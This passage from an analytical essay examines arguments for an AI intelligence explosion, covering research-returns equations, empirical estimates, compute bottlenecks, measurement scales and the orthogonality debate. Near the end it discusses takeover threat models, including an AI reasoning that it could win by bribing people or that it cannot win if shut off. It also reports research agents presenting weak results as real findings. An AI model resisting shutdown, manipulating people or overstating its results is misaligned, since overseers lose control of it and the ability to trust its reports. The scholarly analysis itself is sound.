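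Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if the thing being improved also did the improving. Evolution improved brains from outside, by a process that stayed much the same, whereas an AI system would get better at the work as it went along. In his simple example, computer chips double in speed every 18 months of researchers' working time, and the researchers themselves run on the computers. Successive doublings then take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He does not expect these exact figures to hold, but he thinks they show that researchers who could upgrade their own minds would make faster progress than people, who achieved Moore's law with brains that stayed the same.

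This evidence is enough to reject the most pessimistic view, that every step in intelligence takes ten times as much effort as the last, but not to establish the proportionality thesis. The fossil record stops at the human level, so it is as weak a guide to later returns as the comparison with Turing. Time is also a rough measure of evolutionary effort because, as Yudkowsky accepts, selection for intelligence probably grew stronger.

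Yudkowsky also lists evidence that is less favourable to an explosion. For example, when computing power grows exponentially, the depth to which a given chess program can search grows only linearly, and apparently so does its rating. He concludes that no single law of growth covers all these cases, and that researchers should model the causes of improvement instead of choosing a favourite historical curve.

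### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. He considers their claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low prior probability, the probability we should give it before looking at the particular evidence for it. Such a claim needs strong evidence to become credible. For example, suppose someone gives an explosion a 1% chance and then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. They should raise their estimate to only about 17%.

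This reasoning is correct, but people can reasonably disagree about the starting figure because it depends on what they compare an intelligence explosion with. Bostrom concedes that no transformation of this size has ever happened within a few years, which suggests a very low figure. Hanson compares it with the shifts to farming and industry, and infers that another jump in the rate of economic growth may be overdue. An online commentator whom Yudkowsky cites compares it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky argues that such comparisons are unreliable when everybody chooses a different one. If so, they cannot justify either a very low starting figure or a high one.

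The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Anyone who predicts superintelligence has to show that returns will stay high enough throughout the series. Turing, the fossil record and Moore's law do not show this, so Thorstad is right that the defenders he discusses have not proved their case.

But Thorstad also writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". This is a prediction too, and it needs more support than the failure of his opponents' arguments. He would have to show that returns will fall fast enough and soon enough to prevent an explosion. It is not enough that ideas become harder to find, because growth can still be explosive if each doubling of capability takes less than twice as much research as the last.

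Chalmers divides the burden of proof in a similar way. He asks opponents to say which obstacle will stop the series, and defenders to argue that no obstacle will. Someone who makes neither prediction can remain uncertain without proving anything, but needs evidence about the returns to AI research to become confident either way.

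## What does the record of AI research show about returns to research effort?

If AI takes over AI research, progress will keep speeding up only if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists weigh these two effects with an equation whose main terms they can try to estimate from past research.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. Ord applies it to AI in this form:

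dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is how efficiently AI uses computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher (unrelated to Chalmers's δ).
- λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.8, they make progress only about 1.74 times as fast.
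- β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6 and the amount of labour stays the same, the growth rate falls by about a third every time A doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, growth keeps slowing down. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available to run AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives:

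1. dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)
2. dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)
3. If C is fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, k, so dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

This r is the returns exponent. A gain in efficiency adds AI labour, which speeds research up, but it also uses up an easy idea, which slows research down. When λ exceeds β, the first effect is stronger, r is above 1, and growth is faster than exponential.

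The table compares three cases. In each, efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year.

| λ | β | r | Change in the growth rate with each doubling of efficiency | Years until efficiency has risen 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Rises by 15% | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | None | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Falls by 13% | 21.5 |

In the first case, the equation makes efficiency infinite after 7.2 years, so it must stop being accurate before then. In the last case, growth slows from the start, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 21.5 years. So an r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration but still allows a very large total gain.

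### Estimates from past research

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, the ratio is 1.5.

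Many authors use the letter r for this ratio rather than for the exponent. Both have a threshold of 1, because λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ away from that threshold. In the first row of the table above, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.33. Calling λ/β the returns ratio helps avoid confusion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of the returns ratio with several earlier ones. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with how quickly research inputs had grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also in 2025, started from data on computer vision and adjusted for other kinds of progress. Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both computer vision and language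 models that year.

| Estimate | Field | Central returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
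| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. Davidson and colleagues therefore give about even odds that progress in software alone would accelerate once AI did all the research.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences of the higher figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which they give as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if returns stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back.

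These estimates are sensitive to the assumed rate of efficiency growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that research effort tripled every year, because the staff and chips of leading laboratories both grew at about that rate. They list several published estimates of efficiency growth. One, for pretraining (the first main stage of training) at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold a year, which would make the returns ratio 0.83. Another, also for pretraining, is threefold, which gives a ratio of 1. A third, for the whole process of building a model, is tenfold, which gives 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, but the three estimates put AI research below, at and above the threshold respectively.

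This record is also hard to use for predicting what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips, because efficiency improved while companies were training much larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many of the improvements help most at large scale. If new algorithms help only in larger training runs, research without more chips would achieve less than past gains suggest. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips, and they might have found others if they had expected the supply to stay the same.

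### Falling productivity and high returns

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that research is becoming less productive. It is the source of the figure Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion, an 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law. Because progress continued at about the same pace, research productivity fell 18-fold.

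Even so, the returns ratio was high. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of transistors. Davidson and colleagues report a similar ratio of about 5 for computing power per dollar, though they expect a lower figure for research labour alone. Research productivity can therefore fall sharply in a field where AI researchers would still produce accelerating progress.

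By contrast, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years, and their estimates imply a returns ratio of about 0.32. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses these findings to criticise Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which argues that AI able to replace human workers could make the world economy grow by 30% a year or more.

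In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can be explosive without a returns ratio above 1, because a richer economy also builds more machines and AI workers. Growth is explosive if the returns ratio plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. With a returns ratio of 0.32, any capital exponent above 0.68 is enough. They think the capital exponent should be about 1, because doubling the number of machines and AI workers should roughly double output.

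The Foundation for American Innovation makes three objections:

- The figure of 0.32 would not stay constant if AI supplied an almost unlimited number of researchers. Without a major breakthrough, it would drift towards zero.
- Increasing returns in one business need not add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but customers eventually want something other than pizza.
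- Somebody has to buy what the AI workers produce, and people have limited time in which to consume it.

The second and third objections count against explosive economic growth, but superintelligence doesn't require such growth. The foundation itself expects an intelligence explosion and a large acceleration in science. The first objection does apply to AI research, since an estimate based on thousands of human researchers may not predict well what billions of AI researchers would achieve. But the foundation gives no evidence of how quickly returns would fall.

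### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The derivation of r treats labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power, often a lot of it, to test their ideas. The research group Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling only one of them raises effort by a factor of √2. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, extra AI labour has only half its previous effect, and r becomes 1 + λ/2 − β. In the first case in the earlier table, where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so growth slows down instead of accelerating.

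How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing and designing them better, and the original condition that λ must exceed β still applies. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. That is implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers would then make ever faster progress.

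In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ with data they collected on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace staff with chips, it should use many more chips per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing.

In the first model, σ is 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, companies would use about six times as much computing power per employee. The second model is based on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. These experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow. Here σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

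The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. They based this assumption on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and they warn that their results, especially the second, could be badly wrong if the proportion changed over time.

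Better data on how well small experiments predict what works in large models would help settle the question. If the predictions are reliable, a company can test many ideas with the chips it has. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that other small experiments may reveal little about the largest ones.

The supply of chips need not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) models several kinds of research that help each other. As a simple example, suppose software quality, A, improves in proportion to A^0.8 × B^0.3, and chip quality, B, improves in proportion to B^0.8 × A^0.3. If only one of them improves, its exponent is 0.8 and its growth rate falls. If both improve together, so that A equals B, each improves in proportion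 to A^1.1 and the growth rate rises.

Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and his co-authors find that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues add that better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. Growth that depends on more chips would probably be slower than growth from software alone, because companies have to manufacture the chips.

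### Tasks that AI cannot do

Setting labour equal to C × A also assumes that AI can do every part of AI research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI gets from each chip on tasks it can already do, while capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing the AI workforce.

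Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from how quickly the computing power needed for a given score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, and combines this with three estimates from training. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and laboratories' staff about 2.4-fold, which gives the returns ratio of 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The resulting ratio is 3.45, again with a threshold of 1, but its range of 0.60 to 8.22 extends below that threshold.

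Tadepalli then drew random values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and found that both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out one of the main reasons to expect a slowdown, which is that experiments and training need computing power. The simulation is more useful for showing that efficiency growth is the most important quantity to measure. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

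### How much does a better model help?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more efficiency.
2. If the returns ratio is 1, gaining that efficiency takes about 15% more research effort.
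3. So progress accelerates by itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by more than 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to increase Anthropic's research effort by more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the gain per point even lower.

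But the threshold depends on the returns ratio. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the reported gains would exceed. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models probably help more per point than earlier ones did, so the latest figure could be higher. The calculation is a reason to doubt that acceleration had become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it gives little indication of how far away that was.

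### Faster progress in 2026

AI progress can speed up even when the returns ratio is below 1. Suppose the ratio is 0.75 and research effort doubles every year. Efficiency then grows about 1.7-fold a year in the long run. If companies instead triple their effort every year, efficiency eventually grows about 2.3-fold a year. Progress is faster because spending is growing faster, and it would slow down again if spending levelled off.

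A one-off boost from AI can have the same effect. Suppose r is 0.8 and AI tools suddenly double the pace of research. The growth rate still falls by 13% with each doubling of efficiency, so after five doublings it returns to its level before the tools arrived.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI still did little AI research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that three of its four measures were best fitted by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models. The acceleration therefore looks more like the result of a change of method than of a loop in which each improvement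 speeds up the next.

The most striking new evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record, partly to help the industry agree on safety standards (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

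This is strong evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but it does not give the returns ratio, because the record shows only the results of research, not the effort behind them. Larger training runs, more experiments, more staff and better ideas from AI could all have contributed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of computing power. If so, that would be more relevant to the returns ratio than growth in the number of chips, but calculating the ratio would still require figures for research effort.

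The loss also captures only part of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among public-weight models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of all public-weight models. A sevenfold acceleration in pretraining therefore would not necessarily make capability improve seven times as fast.

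Estimates of how much AI speeds up research give more direct evidence about the feedback. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. These estimates suggest that AI labour now adds substantially to research effort, but they do not show whether the next generation of AI will add enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvements.

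### Agents that engineer better than they research

How much AI can add also depends on which parts of research it can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

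The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budgets. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

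Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since. But Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found similar weaknesses in six recent models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

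These tests are evidence against treating AI as a complete replacement for human researchers, as the simple formula for r does, but they do not measure returns to research effort. As long as people have to choose the questions and judge the answers, their time limits the pace of research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the rest, so the real gain may be larger.

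## Does "intelligence" mean the same thing in every premise?

AI researchers track progress by efficiency, training loss, time horizons and benchmark scores, which do not always improve together. The argument for superintelligence replaces all these measures with one word, "intelligence". Saying how fast intelligence grows requires first knowing whether a single scale can rank all systems, and what number to give each rank. The word must also mean the same thing in every premise.

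### Can one quantity rank every system?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general intelligence, which they call g. Chalmers notes that some critics think no single quantity should be called "intelligence". Even if a single quantity does describe human intelligence, it may not apply to machines.

Which of two systems counts as more intelligent can depend on how their skills are weighted. Suppose system P scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, while system Q scores 60 in both. If the two subjects count equally, P leads by 65 to 60. If writing counts twice as much as mathematics, Q leads by 60 to about 57. Ord points out that researchers have not agreed on the weights. They also disagree about what to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently.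 On that view, a system that masters a range of games from a thousand examples of each is more intelligent than one that needs ten million to play them equally well.

Häggström (2021) gives a way to avoid weighting different abilities in a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A system becomes more intelligent if it improves in at least one respect and gets worse in none. This rule can often rank a developer's new model above its old one. It is less useful for comparing AI with people, because a system that proves theorems better than anyone but plans experiments badly is neither above nor below the human level.

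The recursive argument does not need a complete ranking. Chalmers's formal version replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H, such as programming ability and scientific ability, but it still assigns a number to each system's G.

### One series on two scales

People can agree on how to rank a series of systems but disagree about what scores to give them. In this table, humans score 100 on the first scale, and each system scores twice as high as its creator. The second scale is the logarithm of the first.

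| Generation | Score | Gain | Logarithm of the score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | – | 2.0 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 2.3 | 15% |
| 2 | 400 | 100% | 2.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 800 | 100% | 2.9 | 12% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100% | 3.2 | 10% |

The systems are the same in both columns, but their scores grow exponentially on the first scale and linearly on the second. The proportionality thesis is true for this series on the first scale, where the percentage gain never falls, and false on the second. If superintelligence means 100 times the human score, the systems reach it after 7 generations on the first scale and 658 on the second.

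Chalmers defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and this definition has the same problem. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. If "as far beyond" refers to the difference between the scores, superintelligence begins at 199, and the first generation reaches it. If it refers to their ratio, superintelligence begins at 10,000.

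Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence well enough for the conclusion to keep its apparent meaning. This restriction prevents critics from refuting the argument just by taking logarithms, and defenders from turning slow progress into an explosion by choosing a scale that stretches the upper end.

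The restriction is reasonable, but people's intuitions about intelligence come from comparing people and animals, so they give little guidance on how far apart two systems are when both surpass every human. It is safer to describe what a system at each generation could do, because its abilities and the date somebody builds it don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### Is progress in chess exponential or linear?

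Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, and cites evidence from five fields. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the performance of computer systems with the computing power they used. They found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with these gains:

| Field | Gain for each tenfold increase in computing power |
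|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points |
| Go | 246 rating points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells, after adjusting for wells getting harder to find |

In each field, computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and invites defenders to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential gains.

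Ord gives an example from game ratings. Chess and Go programs usually get Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic quantity, playing strength. A player with ten times another's strength is favoured ten to one and has a rating 400 points higher. A gain of 242 points therefore multiplies strength by 10^(242/400), or about 4. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, which is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in strength, at about 24% a year.

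This undermines Thorstad's inference for chess and Go. If each tenfold increase in computing power brings a fourfold increase in strength, exponential growth in computing power produces exponential growth in strength, though at a lower rate. Thorstad is still right that performance rises less than proportionally to computing power.

Ord's point also helps less in the other fields. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by about a third of a degree, so this improvement took more than eight such increases. Even if we measure accuracy as 1 divided by the error, it did not quite double. For protein folding and drilling, the scales limit growth, since no success rate can rise by 43 percentage points three times in a row.

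The exponential growth of playing strength does not show that intelligence grows exponentially either. Ord concludes only that it is unclear which description is better. Thorstad intuitively favours something closer to a logarithm. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad thinks few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If that is right, Chalmers's restriction to intuitive measures makes the proportionality thesis harder to defend.

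A small percentage gain on a logarithmic scale can be decisive. In 2021 the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, only 23% above the highest human rating to date, 2,882. By the Elo formula, a person with that rating would score about 2 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Anyone who uses ratings to show that progress is slow must also use them to decide how much progress would be enough.

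Better software can also improve performance. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer did. An AI system that wrote better software could make similar gains without more chips.

### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about a series of systems are true on any reasonable scale, while others are true only on some. The table shows how replacing the original measure with its logarithm affects several claims.

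| Claim on the original scale | On the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|
| Each system is more capable than the last | Still true |
| Progress levels off at a certain system | Still true |
| Growth is exponential | Growth is linear |
| Growth is faster than exponential | Growth may be slower than exponential |
| Growth is singular, meaning that it passes every finite level before some date | Still true |

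For example, suppose a system's scores at yearly intervals are 1, 2, 16, 512 and 65,536, given by 2^(t²). This is faster than exponential growth, because the score rises by a larger factor every year. The base-2 logarithms of these scores are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which is only quadratic growth.

Singular growth, by contrast, remains singular on a logarithmic scale. If the score after t years is 1/(1 − t), it reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and every finite level before the first year ends. Its base-10 logarithm rises more slowly, reaching 1 and 2 at those times, but it also passes every finite level within the year.

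Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, so does the other. Growth that is singular on one measure is then singular on the other, so researchers can ask whether growth is singular without first settling which measure is right, though they do need to settle that before calling growth faster than exponential.

The returns exponent r also depends on the scale. Suppose capability A grows according to dA/dt = kA^r, and someone measures B = √A instead. Then dB/dt = (k/2) × B^(2r−1), so an exponent of 1.2 becomes 1.4, and 0.8 becomes 0.6. Two research groups that report different exponents may therefore be describing the same progress. An exponent of 1 stays at 1, so taking the square root preserves the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth. Taking the logarithm does not, because it turns exponential growth into growth at a constant rate.

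### Measures that reach infinity without unlimited intelligence

Not all measures are similar in Ord's sense. Suppose a system does one task an hour. If it fails one task in 10, its mean time between failures is 10 hours, and if it fails one in 100, the mean time is 100 hours. If it never fails, the mean time is infinite, but its success rate is only 100%. A program that adds whole numbers without error has an infinite mean time between failures, but nobody would call it superintelligent.

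Ord compares this with the infinity in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. The infinity appeared at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Decades later, physicists established that it came from the coordinates and not from the black hole.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, behaves similarly. If a system succeeds at least half the time however long the task, its horizon is infinite. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* argues that because a quantity growing exponentially never becomes infinite, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI is to reach an infinite horizon by some date. This would hold even if AI did little to speed up AI research, so faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement.

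Forecasters often extend a curve, so the choice of measure can change the forecast. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives the example of a forecasting model that predicts superintelligence in December 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and in November 2034 if growth stays exponential. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says there is a good argument for eventual faster-than-exponential growth, but little data on how much faster it would be.

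*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* states that an infinite time horizon would not mean an arbitrarily capable AI. Ord adds that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Very long horizons are hard to interpret. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the test has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For recent models, fitting a different reasonable curve to the same results can cut the horizon by up to 35%. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require working with other people. METR notes that it cannot tell from these tasks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project alone or with a manager's usual feedback.

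### Do other abilities follow?

An explosion in one ability matters only if other abilities increase with it. They might not, a possibility Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. AI might keep getting better at programming without improving much at science, solving social problems or making peace. Human test scores cannot rule this out, because abilities that are correlated in people can be uncorrelated in machines. Chalmers expects intelligence, depending on how one measures it, to correlate better with calculation than with wisdom.

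Loose tracking is his condition that a high enough G guarantees any chosen level of H. It still holds if the scale changes, provided the new scale also has no upper limit, but it is a very weak condition. Suppose programming ability doubles in every generation, and scientific ability starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time programming ability rises tenfold. A hundredfold rise in programming ability takes 7 generations and brings scientific ability only to about 3. Raising scientific ability to 100 takes 329 generations. This meets the condition, even though scientific ability grows only at a slow, steady rate while programming ability grows exponentially.

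Greater efficiency may also fail to produce other abilities. Ord argues that even an infinitely efficient system might not surpass people at everything. The problem is greatest where a computer cannot check the answers. With unlimited computing power, a system could write a trillion histories of the French Revolution, but it would still have to recognise the best one.

Chalmers replies that an AI that lacks some ability might be able to design systems that have it. This is plausible for chess, where a weak player can build a strong program and confirm that it wins. It is less plausible for wisdom, because a designer who cannot recognise good judgement cannot easily tell whether a new system has it.

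Chalmers leaves open how strong these correlations are, but he suspects that enough abilities would follow to make an intelligence explosion interesting. Evidence from AI systems in 2026 partly supports him. Their skill at reasoning has spread across mathematics, science and programming, but agents that handle research engineering well still choose poor tests and misjudge their own results. The recursive argument depends most on correlations between the skills that AI research requires.

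### Two kinds of intelligence in the argument for AI risk

An argument can also fail because a word changes its meaning along the way. For example, banks lend money and rivers have banks, but it does not follow that rivers have something that lends money. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this mistake, called equivocation, in an argument that builds on the intelligence explosion:

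1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence (the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a higher level), and in the second it means instrumental intelligence (the ability to find effective means to a given goal).

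Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A Go program may play better than anyone, but it is no threat while it considers only the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that can reason so far beyond the board would not also consider whether winning at Go is worth the harm.

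Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The system can evaluate its goal, but it needs a standard to do so. If its goal is to make paper clips, it will judge any change of goal by whether the change would lead to more paper clips, and usually it would not. It could, for example, if a more powerful system offered to maintain an enormous heap of paper clips if the first system adopted a new goal, and threatened to destroy every paper clip if it refused.

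Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from accepting it. A superintelligent system could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be intelligent enough to reject it. Similarly, it could understand that killing people causes suffering without treating that as a reason to stop.

This reply would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and that discovering them compels the system to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. He also admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal.

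Häggström's reply answers the charge of equivocation, since it gives "intelligence" one meaning under which both premises could be true. It does not prove the second premise, and Müller and Cannon can still point out that people, the only generally intelligent beings anyone has studied closely, revise their goals.

The dispute does not directly affect Chalmers's conclusion, which does not require the orthogonality thesis. Designing a better machine is a task with a goal, so instrumental intelligence is enough. But if advanced systems revise their goals, they might decide to stop building successors, which would be a defeater.

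### Individual intelligence and society's tools

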